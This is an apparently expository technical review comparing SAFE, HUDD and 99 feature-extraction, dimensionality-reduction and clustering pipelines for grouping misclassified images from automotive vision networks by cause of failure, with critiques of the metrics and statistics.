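The experiment used six networks. The gaze, eye, head-pose and rear-seat classifiers process synthetic images, and the steering and car-position networks process real road images. The researchers planted nine causes, four in the images of all six networks and five in the images of only some.

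| Planted cause | Alteration | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random (Gaussian) changes to pixel values | All six |
| Blur | Blurring with a radius of 30 pixels | All six |
| Darkness | Brightness reduced by a factor of 0.3 | All six |
| Scaling | A shrunken picture on a black background, as if from a misconfigured camera | All six |
| Mask | A white mask drawn over the nose and mouth | Head pose |
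| Hand | A simulated hand covering part of the face | Head pose |
| Sunglasses | Dark glasses drawn over the eyes | Head pose |
| Eyeglasses | Glasses that leave the eyes visible | Head pose |
| Everyday object | An object absent from the training set, such as a washing machine, on the rear seat | Rear-seat occupancy |

Together these make 29 combinations of network and cause, and each counts as one failure scenario. For each cause, the researchers altered ten images per class for the four classifiers and 90 random images for the two road networks. They then added an equally large group of images that the network got wrong without any alteration, because a real set of failing images would contain these ordinary failures too. The head-pose set, for example, held 90 images for each of eight planted causes and 90 ordinary failures.

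### Purity, coverage and redundancy

The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that belong to one planted scenario:

purity = max over f of (images in the cluster that show f) / (all images in the cluster)

A cluster covers a scenario if at least 90% of the cluster's images show that scenario. A pipeline's coverage is the share of planted scenarios that at least one of its clusters covers. Attaoui and colleagues define coverage by a simple majority at one point, but they used the 90% rule for their measurements.

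Suppose a cluster has 20 images, 18 noisy and 2 blurred. Its purity is 18/20, or 90%, which is just enough for the cluster to cover noise. The pipeline misses blur unless another cluster consists almost entirely of blurred images. If one more of the 20 images were blurred instead of noisy, the purity would fall to 85% and the cluster would cover nothing.

The redundancy ratio is the number of clusters divided by the number of covered scenarios. If the same pipeline also produced two clusters of ten noisy images each, it would have three clusters for one covered scenario. The ratio would be 3, and an engineer would have to look at three clusters that all show the same cause, noise.

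The average purity of those three clusters is (90 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 97%. Each cluster counts equally regardless of size, so a pipeline can raise its average purity by breaking a cause into many small, uniform clusters. Neither purity nor coverage penalises a pipeline for leaving images out. If a cluster consists of two blurred images, blur counts as covered, even if DBSCAN treated the other 88 blurred images as noise points.

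### Fine-tuning and autoencoders

The 99 pipelines combine eleven ways of extracting features with three options for dimensionality reduction (none, PCA or UMAP) and three clustering algorithms (K-means, DBSCAN or HDBSCAN). Eight of the extraction methods use VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 or Xception, each with and without fine-tuning. Of the other three, one uses an autoencoder and two use different kinds of white-box heatmap.

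Attaoui and colleagues built a decision tree to find out which choices mattered most. The tree repeatedly splits the pipelines by the component most strongly associated with their score, and its first split was on whether they used fine-tuning. The 36 pipelines that used pretrained features without fine-tuning had a median purity of 80% and a minimum of 50.2%. The best of the 36 fine-tuned pipelines reached 44.9%.

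Some of the fine-tuned pipelines did little better than chance. The gaze set contains five groups of equal size, so each would make up about 20% of a large cluster picked at random. On this set, the fine-tuned features with K-means gave purities between 24% and 30%. On the head-pose set, which has nine groups, chance is about 11%, and the same pipelines scored between 16% and 19%. Purity is based on the largest group's share of each cluster, so even random clusters would score slightly above 20% and 11%.

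Fine-tuning hurt because the images used for it contained none of the planted causes. Attaoui and colleagues left them out deliberately, since the planted causes stand for situations that nobody foresaw during training. As the network learned to separate, say, nine head poses, it lost some of the general features that distinguish a noisy picture from a clean one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The clustering then grouped images by the ordinary difficulties of the task, such as a pose on the border between two classes, and mixed noisy, blurred and dark images together.

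The choice of fine-tuning data may have worsened the result. Attaoui and colleagues fine-tuned on the test set, from which they also made the altered images. The feature extractor had therefore already learned the correct class of each original picture, which may have made it more likely to group the altered copies by class. The researchers say they used the test set because it is smaller than the training set and so quicker to train on, but by their own figures it is smaller for only three of the six networks. The experiment is good evidence against fine-tuning on ordinary images to find unforeseen causes. It did not test fine-tuning on images of a suspected cause, which an engineer who has such images could include in the fine-tuning set.

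Autoencoders had a similar problem, because training them only on ordinary images did not reward keeping features that would reveal a planted cause. The nine autoencoder pipelines had average purities between about 28% and 65%, and none covered more than 55% of the planted causes.

### Reduction and clustering have to suit each other

For coverage, the decision tree also split the pretrained pipelines by dimensionality reduction. Attaoui and colleagues report a median coverage of 85% with UMAP and 55% with PCA or no reduction. Their detailed results give lower medians, about 72% and 46%, but a similar gap. They attribute the gap to UMAP moving each image towards its nearest neighbours, which leaves compact, well-separated groups.

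However, the benefit of UMAP depends heavily on the clustering algorithm. The purity and coverage values below are averages of the detailed results over the four pretrained networks without fine-tuning.

| Clustering algorithm | No reduction | PCA, 10 components | UMAP, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 85% / 66% | 75% / 42% | 88% / 73% |
| DBSCAN | 73% / 42% | 81% / 46% | 92% / 95% |
| HDBSCAN | 82% / 66% | 65% / 37% | 70% / 42% |

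UMAP more than doubles the coverage of DBSCAN, helps K-means a little, and makes HDBSCAN considerably worse. The result for DBSCAN makes sense, because its single radius works best when all regions are about equally dense, as they are after UMAP. Attaoui and colleagues do not explain why HDBSCAN gets worse, but the wide gaps in a UMAP layout may cause it to select large groups that contain several causes. The drop in purity fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it.

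PCA may perform better than these results suggest. The researchers used 10 components for every network and algorithm because that number gave K-means the best silhouette on the head-pose network. SAFE's combination of VGG-16, PCA and DBSCAN had a purity of 87.7% in this comparison but covered only 54.6% of the planted causes. The original SAFE method kept more components (100 according to the comparison, 256 according to the SAFE paper), so its actual coverage could be higher.

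The best results came from unmodified pretrained features with UMAP and DBSCAN. VGG-16 reached 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage, ResNet-50 94.9% and 93.3%, Inception-V3 90.7% and 100%, and Xception 88.8% and 90.0%. On five of the six networks, all four pipelines covered every planted cause. Their coverage differed only on the rear-seat images, where VGG-16 covered four of the five causes, ResNet-50 three, Inception-V3 all five, and Xception two. This is weak evidence for preferring one pretrained network to another. The evidence for combining UMAP with DBSCAN is much stronger, because that combination gave the highest coverage with all four pretrained networks.

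Purity was also lowest on the rear-seat images, at 79.7% for VGG-16, compared with at least 93% on the other networks. The pictures come from ten vehicles, so some clusters may have grouped images by car interior instead of by the planted cause.

### Rare causes

In the main experiment, every planted cause had the same number of images. Real failures are less evenly distributed, and a rare cause may be the most dangerous one. Attaoui and colleagues therefore built ten new sets of failing images for each network, with a random number of images for each cause. In the head-pose sets, a cause could have from 9 to 81 images. They called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the failing images in its set, the median share.

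They tested only the eight pipelines with the best purity or coverage in the main experiment, none of which uses fine-tuning.

| Pipeline | Purity, infrequent / frequent | Coverage, infrequent / frequent |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 91% / 100% | 82% / 99% |
| Xception, UMAP, DBSCAN | 87% / 99% | 73% / 98% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 87% / 100% | 71% / 98% |
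| ResNet-50, no reduction, HDBSCAN | 79% / 92% | 66% / 86% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, K-means | 76% / 96% | 51% / 86% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 70% / 96% | 46% / 87% |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 65% / 93% | 34% / 77% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN mainly because of these results. Its lead over Inception-V3 could be due to chance, but its lead over the other six is statistically significant. K-means does badly because it minimises total squared distance, which a small group of images hardly affects, so it tends to split the group among larger clusters.

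A share of 18% is not very rare. Each head-pose set has eight planted causes, which average about 11% of the images each, and only one cause per set was large enough to count as frequent. Roughly half of the "infrequent" causes in the experiment therefore come from the head-pose network, so comparing infrequent with frequent causes also partly compares different networks.

For causes that made up 5% to 20% of the failing images, the VGG-16 pipeline still had an average coverage above 90%. Below 5%, every pipeline did poorly, although Inception-V3 did best. In a head-pose set, 5% is about 20 images, and in some other sets it is fewer than five. DBSCAN can easily treat such a small group as noise.

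The 90% rule also makes small groups harder to cover. If a cluster contains all nine images of a cause and one stray image, its purity is 90% and it covers the cause. With eight images and one stray, the purity is 89% and the cause counts as missed, although an engineer would probably still recognise it. Some of the low coverage below 5% may come from this rule. But the clusters do miss rare causes, so an engineer looking for rare hazards cannot assume that the clusters include them.

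### The number of clusters

DBSCAN achieves high coverage but produces many clusters. The VGG-16 pipeline produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it covered, or 6.21 per cause. Of those clusters, 77 came from the head-pose set, which has eight planted causes. These counts include only clusters that captured a planted cause. In practice, an engineer would also have to go through the clusters of ordinary failures.

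K-means produced far fewer clusters. With VGG-16 features, it produced 19 without reduction and 24 with UMAP, close to one per covered cause. It also missed more causes, covering 17 of the 29 without reduction and 20 with UMAP. Attaoui and colleagues' main results imply higher coverage for K-means, with 23 causes without reduction and 24 with UMAP. The two sets of figures cannot describe the same run, because one lists only two clusters for the steering network without reduction and the other has all four steering causes covered. In both sets of figures, K-means covers fewer causes than DBSCAN.

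The way the researchers chose K may be part of the reason. They tried values from 5 to 35 and picked the value at the bend in the curve of squared distances, which can give a small K. On the head-pose images without reduction, only five K-means clusters captured a planted cause, so at least three of the eight causes had no cluster of their own. An engineer could set a higher K, but would then have more clusters to inspect.

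Attaoui and colleagues argue that the extra clusters add little work. Across all their experiments, three quarters of the VGG-16 pipeline's clusters had 13 images or fewer, and their earlier user study found that five images per cluster are enough to identify the cause. Their tool also turns each cluster into a short animation. Assuming that viewing a cluster takes no longer than viewing a single image, they estimate that this reduces the work by 91% compared with looking at every image.

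This assumption is optimistic. The 91% figure matches a total of 1,990 altered images. Looking at five images in each of the 174 clusters would mean viewing up to 870 images, about 56% fewer than the total. That is still useful, and an engineer who has seen one cluster for a cause can quickly recognise the others. An engineer with less time could use Xception with UMAP and DBSCAN, which Attaoui and colleagues suggest as a compromise. It produced 97 clusters, or 3.88 per covered cause, and did better than K-means on infrequent causes.

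### How well planted causes stand in for real ones

Planted causes are easy to see. Noise, blur, darkness and scaling change the whole picture, and they account for 24 of the 29 scenarios. The researchers also applied most of them at a fixed strength, so all of a network's blurred images are blurred in the same way. Features from a network trained on photographs encode such differences in appearance. A real cause may be much subtler, such as a pupil a few pixels closer to the eyelid, and may vary from image to image. The high purity and coverage are therefore probably close to the best these pipelines can do.

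The scores also exclude any cluster that contains no planted images. Attaoui and colleagues assume that such clusters capture causes that were already there, but a cluster of unrelated ordinary failures would not lower the scores either. This matters especially for UMAP, which can pull scattered images together into false groups that look convincing.

Attaoui and colleagues respond to the concern that they built the data to suit their method. They say that none of the components relies on prior knowledge of the data, and that they have published the data so that others can repeat the experiments with other planted causes. This makes deliberate bias unlikely, but the alterations are still mostly ones that pretrained features handle well.

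All six networks come from the car industry. The researchers expect similar results elsewhere because the pretrained networks have learned features for 1,000 classes of people, animals and objects. But in *CANDOR*, general-purpose encoders did worse than an untrained network on glaucoma images, which is a reason to doubt this for specialised images.

Their most useful reply is a second experiment, on failures they had not planted. For the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, they knew the simulator settings behind each picture and could list values likely to cause errors. For example, a gaze angle of 22.5 degrees lies on the border between two classes. They treated each such value as a failure scenario and assigned failing images to it if their settings were close enough to that value. The VGG-16 pipeline with UMAP and DBSCAN reached 87% purity and covered 100% of these scenarios. Replacing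 DBSCAN with K-means gave the same purity but covered only 51%.

Fine-tuning did better here than with planted causes, which is unsurprising because these failures resemble the images used for fine-tuning. With UMAP and DBSCAN, the fine-tuned pipelines covered 77% to 95% of the scenarios. But their purity was only 52% to 55%, so an engineer would struggle to see what the images in a typical cluster share.

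This second experiment partly answers the objection about obvious causes, because a gaze near a class border is much harder to notice than a blurred picture. But it used an easier rule for coverage, under which each cluster covered its most common scenario, even if that scenario made up much less than 90% of the cluster's images. This rule favours DBSCAN over K-means, because a pipeline with many clusters has more chances to cover every scenario.

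The researchers also left out the failing images that they could not assign to any scenario, which were 715 of the 1,580 head-pose failures and 223 of the 506 eye failures. These may include the failures whose causes are hardest to describe. Of the remaining 283 eye images, 279 showed the same scenario, an unrealistic position of the pupil relative to the eyelid. Almost any clustering of them would have a purity close to 99%, which raises the average over the three networks and makes the 87% purity weaker evidence than it looks. The coverage of rare scenarios is more encouraging, since it included three head-pose scenarios that each made up less than 2% of the images, though again only under the easier rule.

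### Tests by other researchers

Work by other groups supports parts of these findings. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), a study of bias in image collections, clusters DINOv2 features of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It reports that the clusters matched the categories for 81.8% of images with UMAP and 75.1% without dimensionality reduction. This supports using UMAP before clustering, but the test used ordinary images with known categories and did not examine classifier errors.

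*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several reduction methods and clustering algorithms on Android apps and film reviews that networks had misclassified. UMAP with DBSCAN performed best on both. On the apps, the average of silhouette and DBCV was 0.87 for DBSCAN, 0.44 for HDBSCAN and 0.27 for K-means, all after UMAP. With PCA instead of UMAP, DBSCAN scored −0.21.

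UMAP tends to improve both scores whether or not the clusters correspond to causes. Zhang and colleagues also varied one component at a time, starting from UMAP and DBSCAN, so they could have missed a good combination of other methods. For images, they adopted ResNet-50 with UMAP and DBSCAN from earlier work without comparing this pipeline with alternatives.

The dog-picture experiment by Alblas and colleagues comes closer to an independent test with planted causes, and its results are less favourable. Of the five disturbances, only the black bars had a cluster of their own. Under Attaoui and colleagues' 90% rule, coverage would be one in five, despite a silhouette of 0.87. Disturbance strength ranged from 20% to 80% and did not affect which cluster a picture joined, so a planted cause may not need a fixed strength to form a cluster.

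The result from Alblas and colleagues does not contradict the case for DBSCAN, because they used UMAP with HDBSCAN, which also did badly in the comparison of 99 pipelines. Their encoder was different too, and they clustered correctly classified pictures along with the failures. Running DBSCAN on the same disturbed pictures would be informative.

Before relying on a pipeline, an engineer can run a small planted-cause test on it. The engineer alters a few dozen correctly classified images in ways that matter for the product, keeps the ones the classifier now gets wrong, and adds them to the real failures. Some alterations should be subtle, and some should affect only a few images. If the pipeline scatters images with the same alteration across many clusters or discards them as noise, it will probably do the same with failures from similar real causes.

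## Comparing with methods that read the network's internals

The pipelines that did best with planted causes group failing images by appearance, without using information about how the network under test reached its wrong answers. HUDD, the white-box method that preceded SAFE, records which neurons contributed to each wrong output and clusters images with similar records. If a network misread one driver because of the eyes and a similar-looking driver because of the mouth, HUDD has information that SAFE lacks for separating the two images. HUDD needs access to the network and far more computation, and the evidence on whether its clusters are better or worse is less clear than the published comparison suggests.

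### Relevance propagation

HUDD's records are heatmaps computed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The network processes an image as usual while LRP stores the activation of every neuron. LRP then takes the output score of the class that the network chose and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. In a fully connected layer, the relevance of neuron i is

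Rᵢ = Σₗ (aᵢ wᵢₗ⁺ / Σₘ aₘ wₘₗ⁺) Rₗ

where l runs over the neurons of the next layer, m runs over all the neurons in the same layer as i, a is a neuron's activation, and w⁺ is the weight of a connection, set to zero if it is negative.

A network with two input pixels, two hidden neurons and one output shows the arithmetic. The pixel values are 2 and 1. Hidden neuron A has weights of 1 and 2, so its activation is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Hidden neuron B has weights of −1 and 3, so its activation is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1. The output is A plus twice B, which is 4 + 2 × 1 = 6.

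LRP starts with the output, 6. Neuron A contributed 4 to the output and neuron B contributed 2, so those are their relevances. Each pixel contributed 2 to neuron A, so each receives 2 of A's 4. For neuron B, the left pixel has a negative weight, so the right pixel receives all of B's 2. The left pixel ends up with a relevance of 2 and the right pixel with 4. The total is 6 at every layer. The right pixel mattered twice as much to the output as the left, although it is darker.

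A layer's heatmap is the matrix of these relevances. In the example, the hidden layer's heatmap is (4, 2) and the input's is (2, 4). Real heatmaps are much larger. The gaze, eye and head-pose networks use AlexNet, an early convolutional design, and the heatmap of one of its convolutional layers has 169 × 256 entries, or 43,264 numbers per image. HUDD computes a heatmap for every internal layer, on the reasoning that internal layers leave out irrelevant parts of the picture such as the background.

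*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, the 2020 paper that introduced HUDD, prefers LRP to other heatmap techniques because LRP scores every neuron in every layer. The paper rules out Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, on the mistaken ground that it does not work with convolutional layers, which it was designed for. A better reason would be that Grad-CAM produces a single coarse map for a layer, which contains much less information for clustering.

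### From heatmaps to clusters

Relevances can have very different ranges in different layers, so HUDD rescales them. For each layer, it finds the smallest and largest values in the heatmaps of all the failing images and maps that range to the interval from 0 to 1. The distance between images x and y at that layer is then the ordinary Euclidean distance between their rescaled heatmaps:

d(x, y) = √ Σ (Hₓ − Hᵧ)²

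where the sum covers all the entries.

Suppose the tiny network also fails on an image with pixel values of 0 and 1. For this image, the hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 3, the output is 8, and the hidden-layer heatmap is (2, 6). The values in the two heatmaps range from 2 to 6, so scaling them to between 0 and 1 turns (4, 2) into (0.5, 0) and (2, 6) into (0, 1). The distance between the images is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.12. For the 5,371 failing images of the gaze network, HUDD has to compute this distance for about 14.4 million pairs at every layer.

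HUDD then applies hierarchical agglomerative clustering. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges two clusters until only one remains. HUDD uses Ward's rule, which always chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between images and the centres of their clusters. Merging clusters of n and m images whose centres are a distance d apart adds

n m d² / (n + m)

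Under this rule, merging a small group into a large one adds little. Merging two clusters of 50 images a distance d apart adds 25d², but merging a group of 2 with a cluster of 100 at the same distance adds less than 2d². A rare cause can therefore disappear into a large cluster early on.

The HUDD paper rejects K-means partly because of its computing time, and gives the worst-case time for one iteration as n to the power kd, for n images, k clusters and d numbers per image. But one iteration only compares each image with each cluster centre, which takes about nkd steps. For the gaze network with 16 clusters, that is roughly 170 times less work than computing the distances between all pairs of images. The hierarchical method has the advantage that a single run gives results for every possible number of clusters.

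To choose that number, HUDD computes a weighted intra-cluster distance for each way of cutting the tree:

WICD = (1/k) Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) Dⱼ

Here k is the number of clusters, nⱼ is the number of images in cluster j, n is the total number of images, and Dⱼ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j. As k grows, WICD falls steeply and then levels off, and HUDD chooses the k where it levels off. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD, since these should be the most cohesive.

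One of the two biases in this choice of layer favours layers with many clusters. The shares nⱼ/n add up to 1, so the sum is already a weighted average, but WICD also divides it by k. A layer with 10 clusters and an average distance of 2 has a WICD of 0.2, while a layer with 20 clusters and an average distance of 3 has a WICD of 0.15. HUDD would choose the second layer, although its clusters are looser.

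The other bias is towards small layers. Euclidean distance grows with the number of entries, and rescaling the entries to between 0 and 1 does not correct for this. If the typical difference per entry is the same, distances in a layer with 43,264 entries are about 3.2 times as large as in one with 4,096. The layer that HUDD selects may therefore not be the one that best separates the causes, though neither bias makes the clusters useless.

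### What HUDD requires of the user

Besides access to the network, HUDD needs an LRP formula for every type of layer. Formulas and code exist for common types such as convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, but applying HUDD to a network with unusual layers or recurrent connections takes more work.

The engineer must also decide which output to start from. For a classifier, this is the score of the class the network chose. The face-landmark network has one output for each landmark, and the HUDD paper starts from the landmark with the largest error. It then clusters the images separately for each of seven parts of the face, because the heatmap of a misplaced eyebrow has little in common with that of a misplaced mouth. This produced 71 clusters, compared with 14 to 20 for each of the other five networks. IEE's engineers considered the extra inspection justified.

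Heatmaps are also specific to one version of a network. Retraining changes the weights, so HUDD has to compute all the heatmaps again, and the distances between the new heatmaps are not directly comparable with those between the old ones. SAFE's feature vectors stay the same because the pretrained network does not change, so an engineer can use the same feature space to check whether a group of failures has shrunk.

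### The published comparison of SAFE and HUDD

In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) compared the clusters from SAFE and HUDD on three measures, using the settings the simulators recorded for each image. They did not plant any causes of error.

Variance reduction shows how similar the images in a cluster are in one simulator parameter, such as head angle:

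reduction = 1 − (variance within the cluster) / (variance over all failing images)

If the head angle varies a tenth as much within a cluster as among all the failures, the reduction is 90%.

An unsafe value is a parameter value near which the researchers expect errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two classes. A cluster covers an unsafe value if the parameter has a high variance reduction in the cluster and its average there is close to that value. A cluster is explanatory if at least one parameter with unsafe values has a variance reduction above 50% and an average close to one of those values.

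| Measure, SAFE / HUDD | Gaze (GD) | Eyes (OC) | Head pose (HPD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe values covered | 92% / 71% | 64% / 50% | 80% / 60% |
| Explanatory clusters | 86% / 86% | 100% / 57% | 90% / 88% |
| Clusters with a 90% variance reduction | 100% / 93% | 100% / 29% | 90% / 82% |
| Number of clusters | 25 / 16 | 26 / 14 | 24 / 17 |

The figures for SAFE are medians of ten runs, and those for HUDD come from one run. Attaoui and colleagues conclude that SAFE produces more homogeneous clusters and finds more causes. They attribute this mainly to DBSCAN's ability to find clusters of any shape, and suggest that pretrained features also capture things that heatmaps miss, such as edges, corners and the shape of the eye.

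SAFE's advantage in unsafe values is smaller than it looks for the eye network. In the pair of runs that Attaoui and colleagues describe in detail, SAFE covered three values that HUDD missed. Two of these were borders between gaze directions, and there is little reason to expect them to confuse a network that only decides whether an eye is open. Both methods covered the values that Attaoui and colleagues consider relevant, which are those for eyelid opening and for an unnatural pupil position.

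The gaze network is a better test. HUDD covered all eight borders between gaze directions but missed a head turned fully to one side, a head looking far up or down, and an unnatural pupil position. SAFE covered all of these. This fits how the methods differ, since gaze borders relate directly to the network's decision, while head position is easy to see in the picture. But each method was run only once, so the result may be a coincidence.

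For the head-pose network, the list of unsafe values includes 0 degrees on both axes, which is a head facing straight ahead. It is not obvious why this pose would be difficult, and the later comparison of pipelines leaves it out. Both methods covered the two zeros. Without them, SAFE covers 75% of the remaining values in the detailed runs and HUDD covers 50%, so SAFE's lead would be slightly larger.

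### Testing the comparison

SAFE and HUDD differ in their features, dimensionality reduction and clustering algorithm. A difference in their scores could come from any of these, so it does not show that pretrained features are better than heatmaps. For example, HUDD might have scored much higher if it had used DBSCAN, or SAFE might have scored much lower with Ward's rule.

The comparison also uses unequal numbers of runs. Attaoui and colleagues applied SAFE to ten trained versions of each network but HUDD to only one, because computing the distances took too long. Their statistical test checks whether SAFE's median is higher than HUDD's single result, and treats that result as exact. Another training run could have given HUDD a noticeably different score. On head pose, 15 of HUDD's 17 clusters were explanatory (88%), and Attaoui and colleagues report the two-point lead of SAFE's median (90%)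 as statistically significant. One more explanatory cluster would have raised HUDD's score to 94%.

The test is also one-sided, checking only whether SAFE is better than HUDD. All of HUDD's head-pose clusters passed at a variance reduction of 80%, compared with a median of 92% for SAFE, and the p-value was 0.99. In this test, a value so close to 1 suggests that HUDD did better, although Attaoui and colleagues conclude from it that the methods do not differ significantly and that HUDD is not better.

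SAFE also made more clusters than HUDD on these three networks, and a small cluster can have a low variance by chance. SAFE's eye clusters contained about 15 images on average, compared with about 36 for HUDD (506 images in 14 clusters). DBSCAN can also leave out images that don't fit any cluster, while HUDD assigns every image to one.

None of the papers calculates how often luck alone would produce a variance reduction, but the calculation is short. Take 15 images at random, and suppose that they have 15 independent parameters, each with a normal distribution. For one parameter, 14 times the ratio of the sample variance to the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. A reduction of at least 50% means that this quantity is 7 or less, which has a probability of 6.5%. The chance that at least one of the 15 parameters passes is

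1 − (1 − 0.065)¹⁵ ≈ 0.64

About 64% of random groups of 15 images would show a 50% reduction in at least one parameter, compared with about 8.5% of random groups of 36. A method that makes small clusters therefore has a large advantage at this threshold, even if the clusters are meaningless.

Random groups are much less likely to reach a 90% reduction. The chi-squared quantity would have to be 1.4 or less, which has a probability of about 0.0009%. Even with 15 parameters, only about one random group in 7,500 would pass. All of SAFE's eye clusters passed at this threshold, which luck cannot explain. The clusters are very uniform in at least one parameter, although their smaller size may have helped, since splitting a varied group into pieces makes each piece more uniform.

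The 64% is too high because the assumptions behind it are only roughly right. The simulators draw some parameters evenly from a range, and the variance of such samples falls below half the true variance less often than assumed. Some parameters also depend on one another, such as the distances from the pupil to the two eyelids. Chance hardly matters for the gaze clusters, because SAFE's contain more than 200 images on average.

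The test for explanatory clusters is stricter because it applies only to parameters with unsafe values. The gaze and eye networks have seven such parameters, so a random group of 15 would pass the variance condition about 38% of the time under the same assumptions. But the condition on the average is loose. An average counts as close to an unsafe value if the distance between them is less than a quarter of the gap between neighbouring unsafe values. The borders between gaze directions are 45 degrees apart, so half of all angles qualify because they are within 11.25 degrees of a border.

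A cluster can also fail this test and still be informative. In the HUDD paper, some of the eye clusters that failed contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which no simulator parameter describes, and others contained pupils partly behind the eyelid. The two head-pose clusters that failed contained faces with visible white teeth, which stand out in grey pictures and did not appear in the training images. An engineer would want to know about all of these, so HUDD's 57% for the eye network understates how useful its clusters were.

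### Time and memory

SAFE needs much less time and memory than HUDD. For the gaze network, SAFE extracted features in 176 seconds using 74 MB, while HUDD generated heatmaps in 3,920 seconds using 78,641 MB. SAFE was about 22 times as fast and needed about a thousandth of the memory. The difference in time was smallest for the eye network, where SAFE took 160 seconds and HUDD took 958.

The exact ratios are less certain, because it is unclear which images Attaoui and colleagues measured. Their caption refers to the improvement sets, the pools of new images from which SAFE and HUDD choose images for retraining. The gaze network's pool has 72,500 images, which at 256 four-byte numbers per image take up 74.2 MB, the reported figure. But the 1.6 MB reported for the head-pose network corresponds to its 1,580 failing test images, while its pool contains more than 4,000. The times are also odd, because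 SAFE took 160 seconds for the eye network and 176 for the gaze network, although the gaze pool is almost 18 times as large. Either startup took most of the time, or the measurements cover different sets.

The comparison also omits much of HUDD's running time. Attaoui and colleagues write that the remaining steps took only seconds, but also that the distance calculations were too slow to repeat HUDD ten times. The HUDD paper reports that the complete clustering step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours per network on a GPU cluster, and suggests running it overnight. This may be acceptable for a safety analysis done once per release, but it makes trying several settings impractical.

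An engineer could reduce memory use by keeping only one layer at a time. But a single convolutional heatmap still has 43,264 numbers, 169 times as many as the 256 that SAFE stores for each image.

### Heatmaps with the same clustering

The comparison of 99 pipelines is fairer because it tests heatmaps and pretrained features with the same reduction methods and clustering algorithms. It uses two kinds of heatmap, one from the internal layer that HUDD selects and the other an LRP heatmap of the input pixels. Attaoui and colleagues excluded HUDD's original clustering algorithm after it scored a much lower silhouette than the others in a trial on the head-pose network. This suggests that the algorithm had limited HUDD's performance, although the silhouette is weak evidence.

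The results below are averages for the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, and each entry lists purity and then coverage. The columns for planted causes use the equal and random group sizes from the earlier experiments, and the last column covers the failures the researchers did not plant.

| Pipeline | Planted, equal sizes | Planted, random sizes | Not planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% / 96% | 85% / 68% | 92% / 91% |
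| Pixel heatmaps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% / 92% | 84% / 64% | 86% / 70% |
| HUDD heatmaps, PCA, DBSCAN | 55% / 25% | 57% / 32% | 85% / 86% |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% / 100% | 97% / 93% | 87% / 100% |
| VGG-16, no reduction, DBSCAN | 78% / 58% | 76% / 56% | 87% / 62% |

With UMAP and DBSCAN, HUDD's heatmaps almost match VGG-16 on planted causes of equal size. Replacing UMAP with PCA cuts the heatmaps' coverage from 96% to 25%. The choice of reduction method therefore matters far more than the choice between heatmaps and VGG-16, and the 2022 comparison could not separate the effects of these two choices.

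On failures that were not planted, the heatmap pipeline had the highest purity of the 99 pipelines, at 92%, compared with 87% for VGG-16. It covered 91% of the scenarios, while VGG-16 covered all of them. This difference may amount to very few scenarios, since missing only two of the seven head-pose scenarios would reduce the average over the three networks to about 90%. Attaoui and colleagues still prefer VGG-16 because a missed scenario is worse in a safety analysis than a slightly mixed cluster, and this seems right.

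VGG-16 has a much clearer advantage when group sizes vary. Coverage drops from 96% to 68% with HUDD's heatmaps, but only from 100% to 93% with VGG-16. Both pipelines use UMAP and DBSCAN, so the heatmaps must account for the difference. Perhaps heatmaps of images with the same cause are more spread out, which leaves small groups too sparse to form clusters. Attaoui and colleagues don't examine why the gap occurs, but it is the strongest argument for pretrained features in their data, since real causes rarely affect equal numbers of images.

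### Why the averages over six networks are much lower

Heatmaps look worse in the overall results. Attaoui and colleagues report that, over all six networks, the pipelines with heatmaps or an autoencoder had a median purity of 65%, and the best of them reached 70%. Since heatmaps had a purity of 99% on three networks, they must have done badly on the other three (rear-seat occupancy, steering angle and car position). If each network counts equally, their average purity on those three was at most 41%, because the mean of 99% and 41% is 70%.

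The 41% is only a rough limit because the summary it comes from is not exact. That summary gives 50% as the lowest purity in this group, but one autoencoder pipeline scored about 28%. The table with the 99% also differs from the detailed results, listing the VGG-16 pipeline's purity on the three networks as 100% when the individual values of 99.0%, 93.0% and 99.6% average 97.2%. A safer limit comes from the list of pipelines with an average purity above 90% over all six networks. No heatmap pipeline is on it, so HUDD's heatmaps with UMAP and DBSCAN cannot have averaged more than about 81% on the other three networks.

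The kind of network probably matters. The gaze, eye and head-pose networks are all AlexNet classifiers, so the score of the chosen class is an obvious starting point for LRP. A steering network outputs an angle, and a high value means a sharp turn rather than strong evidence for a class. The car-position network locates several cars in one picture, so a heatmap that starts from one car may have little to do with the car the network got wrong. The rear-seat network is a classifier, however, so this explanation cannot cover the steering, car-position and rear-seat networks together. VGG-16 features also had their lowest purity on the rear-seat images, which suggests those images are difficult for other reasons.

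The results for the first three networks are therefore the most relevant to engineers with a plain classifier. For a network that outputs numbers or positions, the evidence favours pretrained features more strongly.

### What each approach misses

Clustering by heatmap can separate images that share a cause of error if the cause affects the whole picture. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. The blur caused both failures, but different pixels may have driven the two outputs, so the heatmaps differ and the images can end up in different clusters. Noise, darkness and scaling could have the same effect.

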